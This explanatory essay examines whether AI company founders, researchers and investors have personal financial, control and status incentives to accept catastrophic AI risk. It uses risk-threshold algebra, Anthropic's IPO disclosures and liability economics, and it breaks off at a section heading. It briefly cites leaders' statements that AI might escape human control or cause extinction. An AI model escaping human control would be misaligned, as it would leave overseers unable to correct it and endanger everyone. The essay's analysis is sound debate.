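# The personal incentives of technology founders and investors to accept catastrophic risk

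## What the dispute is about and who is involved

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. For more than a decade, some of the people who founded or now run these companies have said publicly that the technology could end in disaster, even human extinction. Many of them also stand to gain from building it, because they own shares, control powerful organisations and have reputations that depend on the result. The dispute is over whether those personal stakes lead founders, executives, researchers and investors to accept dangers that the rest of society would refuse.

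The dispute is larger because some people have given substantial odds that AI will go badly while developing it or paying others to do so. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told a summit in Riyadh in October 2024 that AI would most likely be great, but that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that xAI was reportedly in talks at the time to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really, really badly. A year later Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

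The figures measure different things. Musk's "goes bad" could include many outcomes short of extinction, Amodei's figure has no time frame, and Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies by the mid-2030s. Retelling makes the figures even harder to compare. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz said on television that Musk had told him there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) traced the claim to an earlier podcast conversation between the two men. Cruz's version is second-hand and stronger than what Musk said in Riyadh.

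Nobody has a good method for producing such numbers, either. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, told the BBC in 2026 that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in the same Scripps News report that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and that claims of extinction are not. This is a fair complaint about the precision of the numbers, but it does less to resolve the puzzle. When we judge a decision to take a risk, we usually ask what the decision-maker believed at the time, and these people say they believe the risk is large.

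In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Bill Gates.

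### Four terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including extinction. Examples are an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's population and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The term doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving somebody bad tax advice.

A personal stake is what an individual gains or loses from a decision in money, control, reputation, career or life. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on a problem has a stake in its solution even if she owns no shares. A founder's life is also at stake because he would die in an extinction along with everybody else, though Musk has said he would like to be alive to see superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) even if it turned out badly.

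An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large for it to insure against, according to a Wall Street Journal account that International Business Times relayed in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so beyond a certain point the victims would bear the loss themselves. Benefits can also fall on outsiders. If an AI system finds a cure for a disease, most of the value goes to patients who never owned a share.

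The risk threshold is the highest chance of catastrophe at which a given person, or a society, would still choose to go ahead. A little algebra makes the idea exact. Suppose someone gains an amount G if the project succeeds and loses an amount L if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against not building at all. Let p be the chance of catastrophe. Going ahead is worth it on average when (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L, and the two sides are equal when

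p = G / (G + L)

which is the threshold. A founder who counts the gain as 1 and the loss as 4 will go ahead at any risk below 20%. If the public counts the gain as 1 and the loss as 99, its threshold is 1%. At a risk of 10% this founder builds and this public would have said no, and neither of them has made a mistake about the odds.

These numbers are invented, and the gap could run the other way. If a technology's benefits went almost entirely to strangers, the public might be willing to accept more risk than the founder. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about how large G and L are and who receives them.

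Continuing to build AI while giving a high estimate of its risk does not by itself prove that a person finds that risk acceptable. Musk's estimate of 10% to 20% covers the danger from every company and country working on AI, but his own choice concerns only xAI. If xAI closed tomorrow and its rivals carried on, the overall danger might barely change. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that one person's restraint changes little because someone else would build the same thing. Whether or not the argument is correct, someone who believes it can put the total risk at 20% and keep building even if the highest risk he would accept is far below 20%, because he applies that limit only to the risk his company adds.

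### Three charges that get mixed up

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked both companies. International Business Times quoted him making three different accusations. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". Critics often treat these as one accusation, but they should separate them because evidence for one can be evidence against another.

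The charge of gambling is that a leader believes the danger is high, knows that the people exposed to it never agreed, and goes ahead because he stands to gain. A coalition of advocacy organisations has made a version of this charge in a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, as Moran (2026) mentions in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. This is only an allegation. Proof that leaders privately put the risk higher than they admit would support it. Coxon, who is well placed to know but is only one witness, says that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private.

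Sincere underrating is a different failing. The leader says what he believes and doesn't feel he is gambling, but his belief has shifted towards what benefits him. Altman is the usual example. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By the autumn of 2023, with OpenAI among the most valuable start-ups in the world, he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct. Self-interest could explain the change, but so could eight years of watching the technology progress, and just as well. Nor did his view keep moving in the same direction. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) reports that he acknowledged in a September 2026 interview with *Fortune* that AI escaping human control is possible.

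A critic can accuse the industry of both knowingly gambling and underrating the risk, but can hardly accuse the same executive of both about the same risk at the same time. An executive who gambles knowingly must think the risk is high, while one who underrates it must think it is low.

In the charge about competition, most of the blame falls on the situation. A leader would prefer to go slower but keeps pace because slowing down alone would hand the lead to somebody worse. The natural test is whether he would slow down if his rivals did. The most relevant evidence so far is the September 2026 calls for the whole industry to slow down together.

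The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Someone who gambles knowingly might respond to a change in the payoffs, such as a rule that makes him pay for harm. Someone who underrates the danger would not, because he doesn't expect the harm to happen, so it would be better to have people without a stake judge the danger. If competition is the cause, replacing every founder in the industry would change very little, and only limits that bind all the companies at once would help.

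### What the companies are worth, and who holds the shares

Until recently, outsiders had to guess at most of these holdings. Anthropic became an exception on October 26, 2026, when it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a US company files before selling shares to the public. In November it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts staff options and restricted shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The first trade, at $111.50, implied a fully diluted value of about $2 trillion. The shares closed that day at $97.17 and fell 9.1% the next day.

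Swings like these explain why published figures for the same person differ by billions. The number of shares is more certain. International Business Times reports in *Dario Amodei Net Worth* that Amodei held 240,637,980 shares at the end of September, including options and restricted stock, and sold 3,378,378 of them in the offering for about $280 million before tax. CBS News, in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, valued the roughly 237.3 million he kept at $19.7 billion, based on the offer price. His six co-founders hold almost identical amounts. In January 2025, Forbes had estimated his fortune at about $1.2 billion.

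Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. If Amodei keeps his pledge, he will have about $3.9 billion left at the offer price. That is still a fortune, but he would give up most of his financial gain from a rising share price.

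The pledge would remove almost none of his control. The co-founders jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua points out that a founder stays in the LLC as long as he keeps 2% of the ordinary shares he held at the offering, so he could give away 98% and still help direct that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board, but how much this limits the founders is open to question. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he lists this among his main findings. The pledge is therefore some evidence against the suspicion that money drives these decisions, though weaker because it is revocable,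 and no evidence against the suspicion that power does.

OpenAI is still private and has published no prospectus. By December 2026 it had delayed its expected initial public offering to the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had earlier sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

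The best evidence on its leaders' holdings therefore comes from testimony. In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a federal court in Oakland that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. Newsday (2026), which reported the testimony, gave the company's value then as $852 billion, so his share would be around 3.5%. He was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from non-profit to business, and his private journal also became evidence at the trial. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee under oath in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company has reorganised since, but if he still has none, the industry's most prominent executive lacks the most obvious financial motive, and any argument that he has a personal incentive to accept catastrophic risk has to rest on control, standing or his other interests.

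Musk's AI company is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. That valuation includes rockets and satellites as well as AI, so nobody can tell from it how much Musk's stake in AI alone is worth.

Investors and ordinary staff, as well as founders, have large financial stakes in Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of the company at the offer price. CBS News cites an estimate that the typical Anthropic worker could be worth more than $40 million after the offering.

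The table below covers eight people whose names recur in the debate. Two of the risk statements in it need context. After Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised in a message to take as long as necessary to train new systems and named loss of control among the dangers (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). At the All-In Summit in 2026, Musk said that the dangers had become serious and proposed that the leading companies test each other's models before release, the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (2026) reported.

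| Person and role | Stated view of the risk, with date | Known financial stake | Kind of evidence for the stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | AI escaping human control is possible (September 2026) | No equity in OpenAI as of May 2023 | Sworn testimony to the US Senate |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | No number; co-wrote a company post that acknowledged "the possibility of existential risk" (May 2023) | Nearly $30 billion of OpenAI | Sworn testimony in court, reported by Newsday |
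| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Loss of control is among the risks (November 2026); 25% chance that things go really badly (September 2025) | About 237.3 million Anthropic shares, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price | Company filing for the shares; press estimate by CBS News for the value |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI and head of SpaceX | Dangers are serious and growing (2026); 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (October 2024) | Controlling interest in SpaceX, which owns xAI; the whole company was worth about $1.77 trillion in June 2026 | Press report by The Tech Portal for the company's value |
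| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Gives no number, but says the chance is above zero and probably not negligible (July 2025) | Employee of Google's parent, Alphabet; size of holding not public | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Saw nothing in the coming year's work that approached an existential risk (April 2024) | About 13% of Meta's shares and a majority of its votes | Company filing, 2025 |
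| Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia | Said he had never worried about the technology (November 2023) | Between 3% and 4% of Nvidia | Company filing, 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | Called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error (June 2023) | A share in the profits of funds that own AI companies; amount not public | None |

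The entries for Zuckerberg, Huang and Andreessen date from 2023 and 2024, when AI models were far weaker, and these men might not say exactly the same today. There is also no simple relation between money and opinion in these entries. Musk and Huang both have enormous fortunes tied to the growth of AI, but Musk talks about a 10% to 20% chance of things going wrong, while Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. Eight famous people, with figures from different years and of different quality, can't show whether wealth shifts beliefs. Answering that takes studies of many executives under comparable conditions.

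### The main positions

People who have thought about the puzzle give several answers, and some of them hold more than one:

- Founders and senior researchers keep a large part of the gains from success while everybody shares the harm from failure, so they will rationally accept more risk than the public would.
- Investors can lose only what they put in and make most of their money from a few enormous winners, so they reward companies for extreme bets.
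- Competition between companies and between countries sets the pace, and a cautious founder who stepped aside would mostly make room for a less cautious one.
- Most of the benefit of AI goes to the public, and the loudest warnings of catastrophe serve the interests of the people who issue them.
- Founders and their families would suffer in the same catastrophe as everyone else, which gives them as strong a reason for care as anybody has.
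- High pay and ambition distort how executives judge danger, so that even honest and well-meaning leaders end up running risks they do not see.

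## The case that founders and researchers keep the gains and share out the harm

Someone can want humanity to survive, believe that a project might end it, and still have selfish reasons to go ahead. Katja Grace explains how in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), a short article for the research group AI Impacts. Most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so anyone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. Even someone who isn't callous has reason to go ahead if he benefits materially, doesn't value humanity's survival enormously more than his other interests, and faces a danger that is either only a chance or far enough off that he can enjoy the benefits first.

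Grace imagines a developer who must either deploy the largest AI model yet built or try to call off the project. He thinks models become a threat to humanity at some size, but he doesn't know which, and he puts the chance that this model is the dangerous one at 1%. Calling it off would badly damage his career. He cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as he cares about his career, so for him a 1% chance of losing that future is an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career. If stopping would end his career, he'd have to value humanity's future a hundred times as much as his career for the expected losses to be equal.

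Customers can face the same kind of choice. Someone deciding between a $100 AI lawyer and a $10,000 human one may believe that such systems are slowly taking power away from humanity, and be troubled by that, but still choose the AI to save $9,900 because one purchase adds so little to the problem. Critics argue that founders have a much larger incentive of this kind.

Grace expects such situations to be common, partly because in many scenarios the disaster comes decades after the decisions that caused it. That reason has weakened since 2022. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next ten years, and a founder who agreed with him could not count on a long and comfortable life before the disaster. The charge is therefore sound only if it applies even to a founder who would die along with everyone else.

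### How much risk each person would take

Let V be what the rest of a person's life is worth to him if he stays put. Success adds G, and catastrophe leaves nothing. If he goes ahead at a risk of p, he can expect (1 − p) × (V + G) on average, so going ahead pays when

(1 − p) × (V + G) > V

which rearranges to

p < G / (V + G)

This is the risk threshold from the previous section with the loss L set equal to V, because someone who dies loses everything he had left.

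Suppose a founder's gain from success is worth a quarter of the value of his remaining life. With V at 100 and G at 25, his threshold is 25/125, or 20%. For an ordinary person whose gain is worth 1%, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. A gain of a quarter is large, because it means the founder would be equally happy with 40 more years after a success or 50 more years without one. For the ordinary person, 40 years with the technology would be worth about 40 years and five months without it.

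Suppose the actual risk is 10%. The founder can expect 0.9 × 125, or 112.5, which is better than the 100 he has without taking the risk. The ordinary person can expect 0.9 × 101, or about 91, which is worse. Both face the same chance of dying and would lose the same 100, so they differ only in what they gain if things go well. If everybody else on Earth were in the ordinary person's position, the founder's expected gain of 12.5 would come with an expected loss of about 9 for each of eight billion people.

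| Gain from success, as a share of the value of staying put | Highest risk worth taking |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% |

For small gains, the threshold is almost equal to the gain. For larger gains it rises more slowly, and even a person whose life would become twice as good should refuse a risk above 50 percent.

Nobody has measured these gains, and a critic who thinks AI will cure most diseases would put the ordinary person's figure far above 1%. People can also set their threshold for reasons other than personal gain. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set his own limit at 2% and called it his "Faust parameter". Aaronson reasoned that many other things threaten to wipe us out and that AI might save us from them. In the formula, this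 lowers the value of not taking the risk.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also warns against applying such a limit to one model release at a time. A company that accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its rivals. At 2% per release, the chance that humanity survives falls below one half after 35 releases. At the founder's 20% threshold, it would fall below one half after four, if each release offered him another gain of the same proportion.

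The formula also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. If an engineered pandemic killed a tenth of the world's population, a founder would probably survive it, so his expected loss would be closer to a tenth of V than to all of it. His threshold would then be 25/35, or about 71%, while the ordinary person's would be about 9%.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is concern for other people. Suppose the founder also places a value A on everyone else's survival. His threshold becomes G / (V + G + A). To bring him down from 20% to the ordinary person's 1%, A has to be about 24 times the value of his own remaining life. This is less demanding than it sounds, because A covers eight billion people, including his children and friends, and plenty of people would say they value the rest of humanity more than that. But they might not act on it when their careers were at stake,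 as with Grace's developer, who has a conscience and still deploys the model.

Concern for others can also make a founder bolder. If he believes that success will bring enormous benefits to everyone, he'll count those benefits along with his own, which again raises the risk he'll accept. Altman wrote in April 2026 that "working towards prosperity for everyone" was a moral obligation, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. Someone who sincerely believes this could accept a high risk without wanting anything for himself.

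The formula leaves out guilt, so the founder minds dying in his own company's catastrophe only as much as dying in an asteroid strike. Guilt should lower the threshold, since most people feel worse about a death they caused than about one they failed to prevent. But nobody would be left to feel guilty after an extinction, so guilt can restrain him only beforehand, when he can tell himself that the catastrophe probably won't happen.

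A few people also believe that human extinction could leave something of value. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, quote several of them in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. A person who sees AI systems as worthy successors may accept a higher risk of extinction than his wealth alone would suggest. Soares and Yudkowsky present this as a minority view, and nothing suggests that most AI leaders hold it.

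### Money, control and standing

The remaining omission is that extra money is worth less and less to somebody who already has a lot. How much this matters depends on how fast the value falls. Amodei's estimated fortune doubled roughly four times between January 2025 and the share offering. If every doubling is worth the same, as textbooks commonly assume, that gain is worth as much to him as going from $50,000 to $800,000 would be to someone else. If the value falls faster, as many economists think, his gain shrinks to very little. He sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, which will pay for any life he is likely to want even if Anthropic closes tomorrow. It's hard to believe that more money could make the rest of a billionaire's life a quarter better.

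People who plan to give their money away are an exception. Extra money loses value more slowly for them than for people who spend it on themselves, because the thousandth clinic helps about as many people as the first. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave the potential for donations as one reason for accepting equity. Another employee said in the comments that Anthropic gives relatively early staff a three-to-one match when they donate up to half of their equity. So even with their 80% pledges, the founders still have a reason to want the shares to be worth as much as possible.

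The desire for control is harder to dismiss as a motive. In the same blog post of April 2026, written after someone allegedly threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman tried to explain the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human intelligence, had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". He said the ring was the philosophy of "being the one to control AGI", not the technology itself. Altman was describing his whole field and did not say that he had this ambition himself. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring, and said OpenAI did not want "all the power". PC Gamer asked why an unelected executive should then be a stakeholder at all. Still, Altman's account is stronger evidence than a critic's guess, because he is a leader of the industry and he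 named control as a motive that distorts how people in it behave.

A founder can't save control the way he can save cash. Amodei's $280 million is safe whatever happens to Anthropic, but his say over one of the world's most powerful technologies lasts only as long as the company stays near the front. If he stopped, he would lose nearly all of that control. For a founder who cares about control, this could keep G large long after money has stopped mattering.

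People also seek control for unselfish reasons. Häggström notes that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence to benefit humanity, that OpenAI grew out of a similar ideal and distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and then xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each group of founders concluded that the technology would be safer under their own control. They may have been right, or they may have wanted to be in charge and found a good reason for it, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which.

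Founders who want standing, meaning reputation and a place in history, have a reason to hurry. Only one team can be first to build superintelligence, and a founder who waits ten years for better safety research will see someone else do it. Musk said in June 2025 that he had stopped "dragging my feet on AI" because he decided it was happening with or without him. He could "either be a spectator or a participant", and he preferred to take part. Soares and Yudkowsky quote the remark but warn against treating Musk as typical of AI leaders, and they don't think it fully explains even him.

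Some people might value standing or control as highly as a quarter of their own life. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the post about joining Anthropic, points out that many people have been willing to risk death for personal power, glory, military victory, a cause or a scientific discovery. So a leader may risk a catastrophe that would kill him, especially if he thinks the danger is small and the prize great. This is a fair reply to the idea that nobody would gamble with his own life, but it shows only that some people have very large values of G, not that any particular AI founder does. Mountaineers also risk mostly their own lives, whereas an AI founder would be risking other people's too.

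A government could tax the money from AI and distribute it, which would raise the public's gain and bring the two thresholds closer together. But it could not redistribute the status of being first, so to the extent that founders want status, the gap would remain even if the wealth were shared very generously. Some founders may also hope that AI will help them live much longer, though the public could share that benefit.

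### What researchers stand to gain

Money probably matters more to the staff than to the founders. For an Anthropic worker who started on an ordinary salary, the estimated $40 million or more changes where she can live, whether she has to work again and what she can do for her family. Soares and Yudkowsky say pay at OpenAI runs to six or seven figures. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, though nobody in the discussion confirmed the figure.

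Researchers have also faced losing such money. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Staff feared for the company's future, and some feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of equity, according to a later account that Slashdot summarised. The account also describes confusion over the board's reasons and fear that the company would fail to realise its potential.

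An individual researcher also adds far less risk than a founder does. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an OpenAI engineer who thinks everyone will probably die but that his own work barely changes the odds, because OpenAI would carry on without him and Google would carry on without OpenAI. Meanwhile, he gets the salary, interesting equipment and the respect of important people. If humanity survives, he may also gain extra power and fame for being on the winning team. His reasoning about the odds is the replaceability argument, which Grace expects to make such choices more common.

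Under this formula, even a small personal gain is enough of an incentive. Suppose one researcher's work raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. She gains overall if the job is worth more to her than about one hundred-thousandth of her remaining life, which is about four and a half hours if she has 50 years to live. Almost any job is worth that much. But if 10,000 researchers reason the same way and the risks add up, together they raise the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, even if none of them is greedy or reckless.

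Leaving also requires personal sacrifice. Joseph Rotblat was the one physicist to leave the American atomic bomb project after it became clear that Nazi Germany would not build a bomb. *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer* recounts that the head of security at Los Alamos threatened Rotblat, that he was falsely accused of meeting Soviet agents, and that he turned his back on his most important colleagues at a crucial point in his career. He took on all the personal harm of leaving even though he didn't think it would make any difference to the bomb, and a researcher who resigns from an AI company today may see her own choice in the same way.

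The work itself also attracts researchers. Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known statement of this at a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, when he worked for Google. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him whether he thought AI would be a cause for good. Hinton said he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton replied. "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015), which reports the exchange, likens his answer to a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the atomic bomb, that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it.

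Hinton's line, which people often treat as an admission of gambling with human survival, is milder in context. In the same conversation he said that he didn't expect AI to arrive before 2070, so the risk he was accepting was more than half a century away, and the harm he named was political terror. He was still unusually frank in admitting that his curiosity outweighed his worries. He didn't need to mention money, and a researcher with no shares could say the same.

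Hinton's attitude changed when the danger seemed closer. By the time he left Google in 2023, he no longer quoted Oppenheimer, according to a New York Times passage reproduced in *'The Godfather of AI' Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. He told the newspaper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in NextDraft's *Sweet Surrender*). After Hiroshima, some scientists said the problem had been too sweet to resist, and Nielsen thinks they were looking for a way to justify themselves. If he is right, scientists who say they acted out of love of discovery may sometimes have acted out of ambition.

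Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic is harder to explain by ignorance or thoughtlessness. In his post, he said that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also said that the benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify anyone, including Anthropic, developing superintelligence. He then took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Taking the job isn't necessarily inconsistent with these views, because he could think his work makes the outcome a little safer. He planned to accept equity for the time being, despite the conflict of interest, and said his reasons were partly selfish: security, freedom, help for his family, and perhaps having children.

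### Russian roulette and the duty of governments

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, extended the charge to governments. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that private companies were being allowed to "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and that for governments to permit this was "a total dereliction of duty" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

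The comparison with Russian roulette fits the arithmetic quite well. One bullet in six chambers is a 16.7% risk, within the 10% to 20% range that Musk has given for AI going badly. A person should accept one round only if the prize is worth more than a fifth of his remaining life. The founder in the example above would therefore pull the trigger, but the ordinary person's gain would be far too small to justify it. Russian roulette kills only the player, so Häggström offers a gentler comparison that includes bystanders. A taxi driver sees a bridge starting to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers say no. Häggström adds that this driver at least asked, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may depend on what OpenAI releases.

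Russell's conclusion about governments follows from Grace's argument if her premises are right. When private individuals will accept more risk than the public would, appeals to their conscience may not be enough, and someone with authority over them has to set the limit, as governments do with factories that pollute rivers. Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026) that China and the European Union had taken a harder line on regulating AI, while the Trump administration had sought to scrap most state-level rules in the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

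In the same interview, however, Russell said he believed each of the main AI companies' chief executives "wants to disarm" but could not do it alone, because investors would fire him. He added that some had said so publicly and some had told him privately. If so, the founders' own thresholds may be quite low and the decision is not really theirs. This excuse is weaker for Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders, whom investors can't easily outvote. The private conversations are also impossible to check, and an executive talking to a famous critic has good reason to say he has no choice.

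### Whether the stakes change decisions

The arithmetic shows that a self-interested founder would accept more risk than the public would, but the people who know the industry best disagree about whether real founders decide that way.

Carlsmith takes seriously the risk that his own equity could influence him. He says equity can cloud a person's judgement of how safe a model is, and can also give someone who sees the danger clearly a reason to put his own interest ahead of the world's. He thinks the conflict is greatest for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. The Anthropic employee who answered in the same discussion said he didn't notice his equity influencing him at all when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders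 had no reason to take his word for it, and said that his friends, his secure, high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know probably biased him far more than his shares did. If that is typical, taking away everyone's equity would leave most of the bias in place.

Soares and Yudkowsky have reason to welcome an argument that makes AI companies look bad, but they think this one is "somewhat overdoing things". They accept that incentives play a part, but put more weight on a culture that has grown used to extreme risks, the optimism of people who start companies, and a failure to feel the meaning of the words used to describe those risks. They also suggest that the people who really understood the danger in 2015 didn't found AI companies, which left the field to those who could persuade themselves that it would be fine. On this view, founders go ahead because they underestimate p, and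 the size of G hardly matters. Häggström thinks that company and market incentives contribute, alongside the belief that someone else would do it anyway, the belief that one's own company must get there first, and macho confidence that the safety problems will be solved in time.

To show that personal stakes matter, researchers would have to find that leaders with more to gain take larger risks than similar leaders with less to gain, or that the same person takes larger risks as his stake grows. Researchers have looked for such patterns among executives in other industries. An AI founder's decision to continue is weak evidence, since someone who wanted nothing for himself but accepted the replaceability argument would also continue.

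## The case that investors are rewarded for extreme bets

Much of the money behind frontier AI comes from people who do not run the companies. A founder's fortune, reputation and place in history usually depend on one company. An investor may own shares in hundreds of companies, can lose only what he paid for them, and seldom has much say over how carefully engineers test a new model. Critics argue that this makes investors keen to back projects with a small chance of enormous profit, even when there is also a small chance of disaster, because other people would suffer most of the harm.

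### What a shareholder can lose

Limited liability is the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the company does. If a company's chemical plant explodes, somebody who owns $10,000 of its shares may lose all $10,000, but the victims can't take her house. The rule encourages investment, because few people would put money into a distant railway or an experimental drug if the company's debts could ruin them.

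Limited liability also protects very large investors. Amazon and Google would lose a great deal if Anthropic collapsed, but as shareholders they would not ordinarily have to pay its victims as well. They might have to pay for their own conduct, since both also supply Anthropic with computing power. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that a model maker, a cloud provider, the business that deploys an AI agent and the person using it may share responsibility for what the agent does.

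The company may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. An electricity company with $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

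In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident does harm H. Society wants the level of care that minimises

x + p(x) × H

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. If the injurer's assets, y, are smaller than H, and he cares only about his average result, he minimises x + p(x) × y instead. The less he owns, the less care he takes.

The liability rule also affects whether a company takes precautions. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and precautions costing $20 million would cut its chance from 10% to 5%. Expected harm falls by $50 million, so the precautions are worthwhile for society. A company with $300 million can lose no more than that, so under strict liability the precautions would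 save it only $15 million on average, and it would refuse them. Under negligence they would free it from liability, saving it $30 million on average, so it would take them. A company with only $100 million would refuse under either rule.

Axios describes the choice between these rules as a core dispute over AI agents. Shavell's result is a point in favour of negligence, but under that rule a careful company pays nothing for the harm its precautions fail to prevent, so it may still start too many dangerous projects. A court would also have to decide what proper care means for a system unlike any built before.

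The injurers in Shavell's model are individuals, but Shavell (2005) noted of a later version that many, though not all, of the conclusions should carry over to firms. Frontier AI companies are also very rich, so they are judgment-proof only against very large harms. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's value at its share offering was about twelve times the Katrina figure and less than a tenth of the pandemic figure. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that courts could not remedy human extinction at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

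### A fund that needs a few huge wins

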